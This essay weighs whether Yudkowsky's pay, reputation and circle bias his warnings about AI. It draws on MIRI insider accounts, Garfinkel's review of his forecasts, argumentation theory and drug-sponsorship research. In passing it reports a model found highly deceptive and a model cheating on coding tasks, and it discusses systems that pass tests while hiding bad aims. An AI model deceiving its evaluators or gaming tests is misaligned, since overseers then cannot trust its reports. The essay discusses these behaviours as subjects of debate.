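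Yarrow Bouchard suspected that some ideas are attractive in themselves, such as millennialism, the belief that the world is about to end or be transformed. This belief can make a person's work feel momentous whether or not anyone else approves. Bouchard also thought that talking about risk makes people sound serious and intelligent, while talking about an AI utopia makes them sound naive. That would benefit pessimists in general, not just Yudkowsky.

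Eminent people in other fields also find it hard to withdraw a forecast. The Society Pages, a sociology website, discusses 23 people, including prominent economists, who signed a public forecast that failed. When reporters asked them about it, most declined to comment. The writer suggests that people at the top of a profession are the most resistant to changing their minds because they have the most invested in their ideas. That is plausible, but nobody asked a similar group of obscure forecasters, who might have been just as reluctant.

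Extinction is an odd prediction to make for reputation's sake, however. One forum writer pointed out that a doomsayer will be embarrassed if he is wrong, but nobody will be left to credit him if he is right. Yudkowsky could still enjoy the standing in the meantime. He also avoids naming a year for the disaster because he thinks doing so makes people reason worse, which means that no particular date can prove him wrong.

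### Peer groups and opinion

Matthew Barnett, who dismissed the charge about money, thinks people's friends and colleagues influence their opinions far more than their pay does. His example was billionaires who support higher taxes, and he cited the economist Bryan Caplan's explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tax would cost a billionaire $10 million a year and that one more supporter raises its chance of passing by one in a million. Supporting the tax then costs the billionaire an expected $10 a year, which the approval of friends is easily worth.

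This reasoning fits Yudkowsky's readers better than it fits Yudkowsky. A programmer who says that AI will kill everyone loses almost nothing by it, and may get on better with friends who agree. Arguing for this view is Yudkowsky's job, so changing his mind would affect him directly. He also didn't pick up the view from the group. Another commenter noted that he had been predicting technological doom or salvation on mailing lists since he was a teenager. The group formed around him, but its members could still make it harder for him to leave by rewarding him each time he repeats what they already believe.

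In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett wrote that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. He thought such reactions resembled those of a cult. In the replies, one reader objected that most effective altruists regard his accuser as a fringe figure, and another defended the accuser's record in the community. One insult is weak evidence about thousands of people, and the accuser may have objected to the company more than to Barnett's opinions. But anyone who was privately becoming less worried about AI could have read the insult as a warning of what might happen if they left the community.

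Peer pressure can also make people too calm. In *aog's Shortform*, aog sorts people who think about AI risk into several "scenes". One includes MIRI, LessWrong and Pause AI campaigners, who mostly expect disaster and want to stop development. Another includes METR, Anthropic and the safety researchers at Redwood Research, who try to make the present course safer. A third centers on Epoch AI, and Barnett has written the most about its ideas. aog suspects that most opinions about AGI spread through social networks and popular writing, although people within each scene still disagree about a lot.

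If aog is right, Barnett's argument applies as much to his own views as to Yudkowsky's. aog's point also suggests that Yudkowsky would still have friends if he became more moderate, since the people around Redwood and METR already take the danger seriously without thinking disaster nearly certain. He would lose his place as the leading pessimist but would probably keep some people's respect.

### Trusting Yudkowsky or Soares

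Critics can find evidence of self-importance in Yudkowsky's own writing. In 2017 he wrote in *Six Dimensions* that an adequate AGI project essentially has to trust him or his close colleague Nate Soares, because he thought hardly anyone else could see what was wrong with a plan for making AGI safe. He had concluded that the world needed one of the two of them to solve what he saw as its most important problem.

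The statement could be both flattering and true, since alignment was a small, new field in 2017 and someone in it had to be the best judge. But Yudkowsky offered no test that would let a stranger show the same ability or let outsiders check his own. MIRI soon closed most of its research, so anyone who accepted the claim was relying mainly on his reputation.

He has since given up this role, at least for the foreseeable future. The worldwide ban he now wants would leave no AGI developers to trust him. Someone who mainly wanted to be indispensable to those developers would hardly ask governments to stop them, though Yudkowsky's campaign has made him much better known to the public.

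Yudkowsky also says he doesn't want people to just take his word for things. He complained in *AGI Ruin* that the field needed people who could have written such a list unprompted. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that someone who claims to be the only responsible adult is in effect telling everyone else to defer to him. Yudkowsky may sincerely want independent thinkers around him and still write in a way that discourages them.

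People also complain about how MIRI treats those who disagree. One forum critic wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues respond to nearly any criticism by flying into a rage and trying to humiliate the critic. Someone who worked at MIRI replied that this seemed false. The accusation is too sweeping to test, but a smaller incident is better documented because Bensinger, a MIRI employee, published it himself. He had written about the views of the philosopher Will MacAskill, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, called the description "a ridiculous straw man". Shlegeris at first suspected dishonesty or sloppiness, but then decided that Bensinger had failed to understand that MacAskill worries about an AI takeover and wants regulation to help prevent one.

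Bensinger posted the conversation, which someone guarding the group's image would probably have avoided. But if Shlegeris was right, the incident illustrates how loyalty to a group could distort its members' opinions without anyone lying. People who spend most of their time with allies can lose track of what their opponents believe and then reject arguments that nobody has made.

### Accounts from inside MIRI

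*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by Jessica Taylor (2021), is the most detailed complaint by a former employee. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning.

Taylor recalls that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. They told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. These rules came before the 2018 policy, which Soares presented partly as a way for colleagues to share ideas more freely.

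When Taylor doubted that AGI was near, people tried hard to change her mind. They also discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, saying that discussing the subject openly would bring AGI closer. One member of the community told her that if she disagreed with Yudkowsky about this, she must think she was better than him at "meta-rationality". Taylor added that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject that argument. Several people said that without him there would have been no real chance of saving the world.

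Taylor also recalled that Anna Salamon, who then ran CFAR, was unhappy that Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that the community had to agree on who its leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar was selectively lowering people's opinions.

A former colleague whose time at MIRI almost exactly matched Taylor's confirmed much of this. The colleague agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had sharply shortened their forecasts and repeatedly tried to persuade the staff, but saw nothing sinister in that, since the two believed what they were saying and a team works better if it takes its leaders' main assumption seriously. The colleague didn't remember any rule against knowing, at least in outline, what others were doing. Staff used to joke about how much MIRI's chances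 would fall if a bus hit a particular researcher. They usually agreed that losing Yudkowsky would do more damage than losing any other one person, but that losing a couple of the others together would be worse.

Much of the argument over Taylor's essay was about mental-health crises among people connected with the two organisations, including her own in late 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed Vassar's circle for making people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that before she talked to Vassar she had felt that people around her were acting harmfully, and that discussing it with him and others had been a relief. A reader who accepts Alexander's explanation might give less weight to Taylor's interpretation of MIRI's leaders, but the former colleague independently confirmed the shorter forecasts, the attempts at persuasion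 and some of the secrecy.

Taylor's criticism also came with praise. She did some of her best research at MIRI, didn't regret choosing it over Google, and called Yudkowsky a philosopher of world-historical significance, though not on the level of Kant, Turing or Einstein.

These accounts describe pressure on Yudkowsky's staff rather than on him. It could still have affected his thinking, because a leader whose employees hesitate to contradict him is slower to find out when he is wrong. Secrecy makes this worse, since doubters can't examine reasons that nobody will disclose. Agreement inside MIRI was therefore poor evidence that AGI was near, but the forecasts weren't necessarily bad. Taylor mentions a prominent researcher who was telling people in early 2017 that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away (between 2022 and 2032), which looks far more reasonable now than it did then.

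### Garfinkel's review of his forecasts

In June 2022, soon after "death with dignity" frightened many readers, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined whether Yudkowsky's past forecasts justified so much trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence and acknowledged that he had cherry-picked them.

Two of the forecasts clearly failed. When he was about twenty, he warned of extinction through nanotechnology. In 2001, his institute expected to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also announced a new programming language, Flare, that would supposedly solve problems no other language realistically could.

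Garfinkel's next example was Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement", which would rewrite its own code and improve explosively. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky thought that was too fast except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel considered even ten orders of magnitude an extreme forecast that needed much better support than Yudkowsky gave. One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that the design of a mind can't be very complicated because the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, but a short program may still need an enormous amount of computation to learn anything.

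Later events counted against Yudkowsky's idea that a small team could build a powerful AI in a basement. Developers needed vast amounts of computing power and data, and AI changed the economy well before any sudden takeover. Jared Kaplan has described the recent importance of better methods, which supports Yudkowsky's view a little, but those methods still run on thousands of expensive chips. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project that tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand and now looks like a dead end.

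Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated some early arguments for AI risk as much stronger than they were. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the usual arguments still assumed a very sudden leap in AI ability. Another argument is based on the way inconsistent preferences can lose someone money. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit, three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent that follows certain rules of consistency acts as if it were maximising some measure of value. Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning in a 2016 talk to explain why advanced AI would pursue goals relentlessly. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that almost any behaviour maximises something. A robot that only twitches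 is consistent if it values twitching, so consistency alone doesn't make an AI dangerous.

Garfinkel's last example was that Yudkowsky had apparently never publicly taken these mistakes into account. This is a little unfair, because in an essay written partly as a dialogue, Yudkowsky quoted his 1999 forecast that AI would surpass humans in 2020 and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. He accepted that readers might find it relevant, and said he had at least been wrong plainly enough to notice. But he didn't explain why his present forecasts should be more reliable, which is what Garfinkel wanted to know.

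Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

He later conceded that he had not properly supported this conclusion, because he had hardly tried to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's early insight into the problem. He also regretted not explaining how he had found his examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away with a worse opinion of Yudkowsky's record. When he wrote the review, he used the cases that came to mind first. He had wanted to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he wasn't sure he could defend that, so he called the examples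 cherry-picked instead. He thought he might drop the example about consistency. He still believed that the record suggested a bias toward dramatic predictions, and he warned that the pioneer of a theory may be too attached to it.

Some readers thought the review was very unfair. One compared the 1999 forecast to a high-school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky tells visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The same reader agreed with Yudkowsky about most of the later examples and didn't see why Yudkowsky should apologise for opinions he still held. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide that a technology is about to kill everyone and then start an institute to deal with it. Another participant added that a forecast stays on Yudkowsky's record even if he disowns it.

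The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that breaking new ground is much harder than forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people who lack such a record never made a bold claim. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's. Shah replied that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it makes a lasting difference in more than half.

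Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his percentages. It also weakens the charge about reputation, because his two clearest failures date from around 1999 to 2001, when he had little public standing to protect and was already predicting the end of the world with great confidence. That confidence may be excessive, but it can't have begun as a defense of his fame.

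### The two changes of mission

Yudkowsky's best answer to the charge is that he has publicly changed course twice. He described both occasions on 2 February 2026, in the forum exchange about his pay. In 2001 he realised that alignment might be a problem and told the institute's main financial supporter, who had been funding it to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he announced that he didn't expect technical work on alignment to finish in time, and that MIRI would mostly turn to warning the world.

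The change in 2001 is more impressive. The institute was about a year old and depended heavily on a funder who wanted the opposite of what Yudkowsky was now proposing. No large community of people worried about AI existed to reward him for sharing their concern. He risked his funding and admitted that his original plan was dangerous, and he could not have known that the new position would eventually make him famous.

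By the time of the second change he had a large audience, and much of it was already frightened. But he had to tell that audience that the research he had spent most of his adult life on was not going to succeed. That was painful to admit for someone who had written that a project must trust him or Soares. But he could still say that he had been right about the problem and that it was even harder than he had thought, so this was less painful than it would have been to admit that the danger was small.

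Both times he changed course, he became more alarmed. These changes are good evidence that he will abandon a plan, disappoint a supporter and admit failure, but much weaker evidence that he would tell his followers to stop worrying, which is what the critics doubt. He wrote that if he had to change course a third time, history suggested he would keep his job. But in that history his supporters stayed with him as he became more alarmed, and they might not stay if he became less alarmed.

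The personal sacrifices involved in the changes don't settle the matter either. In the same exchange, Barnett offered his own lack of profit as evidence of sincerity. A commenter called Nick K. replied that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves. Yudkowsky's story since about 2003 has been that he understands a danger that others underestimate. The announcement in the early 2020s fitted that story, whereas the change in 2001 overturned an earlier one.

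Yudkowsky no longer says that nanotechnology is about to destroy the world unless AI arrives first, although Garfinkel could not find out when he stopped believing it. He gave up a frightening forecast, but hardly anyone knew him for it, and by the time its deadline passed he was already warning about AI instead.

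## How to weigh a motive against an argument

If the critics are right that Yudkowsky's salary and reputation make it hard for him to notice good news about AI, readers could reasonably trust his unsupported word a little less. They could also use his donors' money to explain why so many people have heard his warnings. But some critics wrongly treat his motives as an answer to his arguments.

### Why a motive can't refute an argument

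Logicians call a reply that attacks the speaker an ad hominem, Latin for "against the person". According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, textbooks typically count the charge of a self-interested motive as one kind and dismiss it as irrelevant. The philosopher Douglas Walton (2012) wrote in *Personal attack in argumentation* that such an argument is not always fallacious. Courts, for example, let lawyers question a witness's honesty, because a jury often has little besides the witness's word.

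Whether a personal attack is fair depends largely on what the critic concludes from it. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for testing such an attack. The most useful here is whether the critic claims only that the speaker deserves less credibility, or that what the speaker says is false. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child has a fair reason to doubt the parent's sincerity. But if the parent produces a photograph of a smoker's diseased lungs, the parent's own smoking doesn't weaken that evidence. Similarly, Yudkowsky's argument that an AI system can pass an ethics test without having the right values is equally good whether he earns $600,000 a year or nothing.

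Judging a belief by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign donations instead, we might admire her courage, but her sacrifice wouldn't make the position right either. So Yudkowsky's defenders can't establish that AI is dangerous by pointing to the money he gave up early in his career.

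Yudkowsky holds much the same view. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he recalls that the chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure, so its origin in a dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky warns readers not to expect good information about a technical question from psychoanalysing the people involved, and writes that if technical arguments exist, "they get priority". He does think people should distrust a speaker with bad motives who offers only personal authority. This rule helps Yudkowsky, whose own motives are under attack, but Walton and Klement reached similar conclusions without any stake in the dispute over AI.

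An honest speaker can also face charges of bias whatever they say. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) describes Wilma, a coal company board member who says that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem. Bob points out her job, which is fair, especially if she hadn't mentioned it. But if she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have accused her of contributing to it. Many people in the AI dispute are in a similar position. When Dario Amodei says that AI is dangerous, people suspect him of advertising its power, and if he said it was safe, they would suspect him of protecting Anthropic's sales. Yudkowsky looks self-interested when he warns about AI while on MIRI's payroll, but he would also look self-interested if he joined an AI company and became more optimistic.

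Krabbe and Walton solve this by letting the charge shift the burden of proof onto the speaker, as long as the speaker has a real chance to meet it. Wilma could cite an investigation by an independent agency. Yudkowsky could cite the companies' own unwelcome findings, such as OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6.1 Astra was highly deceptive. A critic who replies that nothing Yudkowsky cites can count, because of who he is, is no longer discussing AI.

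### When a layperson should look at interests

Most people can't check how a neural network acquires its aims. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can sensibly choose between two people who both claim to be experts. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree with each, the credentials and ratings others have given them, their interests or biases, and their track records.

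Goldman thinks a layperson can use experts' interests to decide which of two to trust when there is excellent evidence that one is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on. Those conditions rarely hold in this dispute, because many of the best-known people on either side run an AI company, work for one, invest in one, or draw a salary from donors who fear such companies. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, suggests that more often than not, people have to choose among experts who may all be biased.

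Goldman worried even more about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders have trouble seeing them. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate their evidence, particularly to outsiders. AI safety researchers who rely on a few worried donors could easily do this, and so could engineers who own shares in their employers. In both groups, colleagues who support each other's claims may all be responding to the same pressure.

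Laypeople can learn something from a debate even when they can't follow all of it. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes that as a sign that the first knows more. He is warier of speed and polish, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much. A reader who doesn't know whether training resembles evolution can still check whether Yudkowsky and Soares have answered Mechanize's point that gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, and whether Mechanize has answered their point that good behaviour can hide a bad aim.

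Goldman thought past performance might be the best evidence. In his example, most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction that way, but people can check smaller forecasts, such as whether new models will keep developing unwanted aims.

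### How much an interest takes off someone's word

The effect of a motive on testimony is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. An expert then says that it is, without giving reasons. This expert asserts a claim like this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. (All these figures are invented.)

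Of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false. The expert would assert 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones. Since 18 of those 26 claims are true, the reader should now give the claim a probability of 18/26, or about 69%.

If the expert has an interest in sounding the alarm that is strong enough to make them assert 60% of the false claims, they still assert 18 true claims but now assert 48 false ones. The probability that a claim they assert is true is then 18/66, or 27%. The table shows other possibilities.

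| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Belief after the warning, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 53% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |

A reader who had trusted the expert completely would drop from 69% to 27% on learning about the interest, which is still higher than the 20% the reader started with. The reader might feel that the drop was evidence that the danger was imaginary, but even an expert who would give the warning 90% of the time whatever the facts were would only return the reader to 20%, as if the expert had said nothing.

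The warning would count against the danger only if the expert were more likely to give it when the danger wasn't real than when it was, as in the last row. Klement calls this way of forming beliefs "anti-reliable", as distinct from merely unreliable. Wishful thinking is unreliable, and so is consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. But the eight-ball is right about half the time, so its answer is no reason to believe the opposite. A teenager determined to disagree with everything their parents believe might be anti-reliable. Nobody has suggested that Yudkowsky would keep quiet about a real danger and warn only about an imaginary one.

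Critics who bring up his motives seldom say how much they think those motives raise his rate of false alarms. A rise from 10% to 20% would leave the reader 53% confident in his warning, while a rise to 60% would leave the reader only 27% confident. Because he held his main views long before he was well paid, money seems more likely to have raised the rate a little than a lot.

Yudkowsky's two failed forecasts from around the turn of the century suggest that he gives false alarms fairly often, for whatever reason. His salary affects the same number in the calculation, the rate of false alarms, so a reader who has already marked him down for overconfidence shouldn't mark him down by the full amount again for it. His record is the better guide, although two failures are a small sample, because it shows mistakes he has made, whereas a motive only suggests that he might make them.

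Agreement from other people needs similar care. If a second expert, as reliable as the first one was without the interest, reached the same conclusion independently, the reader's 69% would rise to 95%. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds nothing if they would agree just as readily when the first was wrong. This applies to a guru's devoted followers, who agree with everything, and also to someone who agrees with only 40% of the guru's claims, if the rate is the same for true and false ones. So if a thousand LessWrong readers believe in the danger because Yudkowsky does, their agreement adds no evidence to his. Agreement counts for more when it comes from readers who looked for flaws in his case and would have left if they had found any.

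### Arguments that readers can check

The calculation applies to a bare assertion. Readers can judge a claim better when the person making it gives reasons, as Yudkowsky explained in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences. He gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is running. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%. Learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate, so in the language of probability the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

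Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. A layperson who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that a good argument probably exists. But a layperson who has seen and understood the whole argument doesn't need to infer anything. In symbols,

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

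A salary could also have caused the expert's belief, so the belief is weaker evidence that a good argument exists. This is why the reader's confidence fell to 27% in the calculation. Once the reader has the argument itself, the calculation no longer uses the expert's belief, so the salary no longer matters either.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent with a long arrest record. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks, anyone would more readily believe Barry. If both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Barry's fame hardly matters.

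This works only for listeners who can follow the technical case. Everyone else has to rely on the speaker's authority because, Yudkowsky writes, the arguments are "just impressive noises" to them. He also admits that authority always keeps some weight, even for people who can follow the case. A better expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and a listener can't tell from an argument alone what it omits. Some steps also depend on a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire.

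A commenter under *The Genetic Fallacy* thought these omissions were serious enough to justify discounting anyone who profits from persuading people, however good their evidence looks. The commenter imagined a drug company scientist who honestly and carefully proves that a new drug doesn't cause a particular side effect. The proof is sound, but nobody looked for other side effects because everyone was working on that one question. This is a good reason to look for what someone with a stake in the conclusion has overlooked, but not to ignore the proof.

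Yudkowsky's public case mixes arguments that readers can check with judgements they have to take largely on trust. Readers can follow the claim that a system trained to pass tests may care only about passing tests, and can look for evidence for or against it. But the claim doesn't imply that extinction is more than 90% likely. That figure depends on how much weight he and his colleagues give to dozens of considerations. Someone who suspects him of bias should therefore be more sceptical of his percentages than of his arguments.

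When research is secret, outsiders can't check the arguments and have to rely on testimony. Donors who couldn't read MIRI's closed research, for example, had to take the word of people whose jobs depended on donations. It is quite reasonable to ask about motives in that situation, even when the people seem honest, because the argument that would make their motives irrelevant isn't available.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky as an advocate of closure, because the more research he persuades people to withhold, the more everyone has to care about the character and interests of those who withhold it, including him. The same applies to an AI company that says it has a good safety method but can't describe it, or to an official who bans a line of research for reasons that have to stay secret. An inspector can reduce the problem by giving the public at least one witness with no stake in the result.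 But Yudkowsky's argument that AI is likely to kill everyone doesn't depend on MIRI's hidden research. He has published his reasons at great length, so MIRI's secrecy isn't a good reason to ignore them.

### What reaches the audience

Motives can affect which views the public hears without changing what any researcher believes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect disaster and 950 don't. Worried donors pay for 40 of the 50 to write books and give interviews, while only 10 of the other 950 speak publicly. The public then hears from 50 researchers. Of these, 80% expect disaster, compared with 5% of the whole field, even though no one has lied or changed their mind for money.

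Here, the donors' money is a good explanation of why the view is so widely heard, and a reason not to judge expert opinion by counting interviews. It doesn't show whether the 50 are right. It also means little that the head of an organisation founded to warn about AI is worried about AI, since someone who wasn't worried probably wouldn't want the job.

Speakers also choose which facts to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

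The same true report of three heads can support very different conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin, each head doubles the odds, and the chance that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance falls to about 6%. If the speaker wants people to believe the coin favours heads and always names three heads when there are at least three, the chance is about 59%.

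Lists of alarming or reassuring incidents are selective in the same way as the report of the coin flips. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book collects cases of AI models misbehaving, and a company's product page collects cases of AI models being useful. To judge either list, readers need to know how many other cases there were. A test designed and announced in advance is more informative because the cases are chosen before anyone knows the results, like choosing the three flips before tossing.

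Yudkowsky thinks hearing from two opposed advocates is almost as good as hearing from one curious investigator, because each has a reason to report what the other leaves out. Courts rely on this, but it works best for questions with two possible answers, and Yudkowsky warns that real problems often have many sides. Someone who listens only to MIRI and Mechanize could easily overlook the view that AI is moderately dangerous, or that the main danger is a small group gaining too much power.

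He also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as "filtered". A person who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to assume there are more just because an opponent didn't mention any. In that case the opponent's facts still count, even if the opponent chose them for effect.

### What drug research shows about sponsors

The best measurements of how financial interests affect research come from medicine. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The study covered only one kind of research, and larger reviews have found smaller differences.

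Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is much broader. Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and Andreas Lundh and four colleagues did this review. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Two people independently chose the papers and extracted the data, and the team combined the results where it could. A risk ratio of 1.27 in the table means that sponsored studies had the listed result 1.27 times as often as the others.

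| Result | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Findings on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own findings | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

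Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is wide enough to fit a large effect in either direction. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), and the reviewers found no difference on the other standard signs of a badly run trial. They concluded that company sponsorship leads to more favourable results through some bias that the usual checks don't catch.

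A ratio of 1.27 could mean a large loss of reliability. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies favour 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. They then favour 50% of drugs overall, and a drug that gets a favourable study has a 90% chance of working. Sponsored studies would favour 1.27 times as many, or 63.5%. If they still favour 90% of the drugs that work, they must favour 37% of those that don't, and a drug that gets a favourable study then has only a 71% chance of working. These figures are invented too, apart from the ratio, and they assume the worst explanation for it. If companies instead sponsor studies of more promising drugs, their favourable results could be as trustworthy as anyone else's.

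Studies sponsored by drug companies often drew conclusions that their own findings didn't support. Yudkowsky, like any writer with a stake in the AI debate, may likewise draw unsupported conclusions from accurate facts. A reader should therefore look closely at the step from "this model cheated on coding tasks" to "everyone will die".

In other respects the comparison is weak. A drug company profits when a drug looks good, but MIRI's donors don't obviously profit when AI looks dangerous, and some of them own shares that would lose value under a ban. The company usually holds the raw data, while most of the evidence in Yudkowsky's public case comes from other people's models and experiments. The reviewers could also compare many studies with and without sponsors, but nobody can observe what Yudkowsky would have argued if he were unpaid. So the review is good evidence that funding can bias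 sincere professionals in ways that ordinary checks miss, but it can't show how much funding has biased him.

An AI company that tests its own model for safety is a much closer match. It sells the product, designs many of the tests, holds the data and decides how much to publish. If drug trials are a guide, it may well run its tests carefully and still describe the results too favourably.

### The interests on the other side

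Mechanize wants to automate all valuable work, so its founders would lose a great deal if governments adopted the ban that Yudkowsky wants. One founder, Matthew Barnett, admits that he stands to profit from his views. But he held those views before they paid well, just as Yudkowsky held his.

A fair reader should treat the two sides alike. Anyone can check Mechanize's argument that natural selection is a much cruder tool than gradient descent, so the founders' shares are irrelevant to it. Their forecast of a long stage in which people can safely correct AI's faults depends much more on judgement. Readers who discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster because of his salary should also discount that forecast because of the founders' shares, and probably by more, if Barnett is right about how much more he stands to gain.

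AI companies have an even larger stake, and they lobby as well as publish essays. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, as saying that technology companies have a long history of telling the public one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. A reader can give the company credit for that and still put more weight on what it lobbies for, since lobbying costs more than making public statements.

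Readers may also suspect the AI industry of involvement in the attacks on AI safety groups that circulated in September 2026. Industry money would be a good reason to check those attacks closely and might explain why so many people saw them, but it wouldn't make them false. Without knowing who paid for the research, anyone can object that the $5.9 billion attributed to one network of donors may include money for work unrelated to AI.

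### Warnings from people with the opposite interest

People who work for AI companies have strong reasons to hope that AI is safe, so their warnings should count for more than MIRI's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such an employee would speak up 30% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't. A warning from that person would raise a reader's belief from 20% to 79%, compared with 69% for the disinterested expert. If the same person said nothing, belief would fall only to about 15%, because most such employees would keep quiet either way. The silence of thousands of engineers is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

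Several people at the leading companies did speak up in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. The researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

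Some of these warnings are better evidence than others. Pachocki's came within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, so a cynic could call it advertising, and rules that slowed everyone down might suit a company that was already ahead. It is harder to suspect Coxon of such motives, having given up a job at a leading AI company. Hubinger publicly criticised his employer's readiness, which must have been uncomfortable, but he used to work at MIRI, so his opinion isn't independent of Yudkowsky's. The 1,386 employees who signed the call for an international effort to pace AI research aren't all independent of one another either, since many work together and read the same things.

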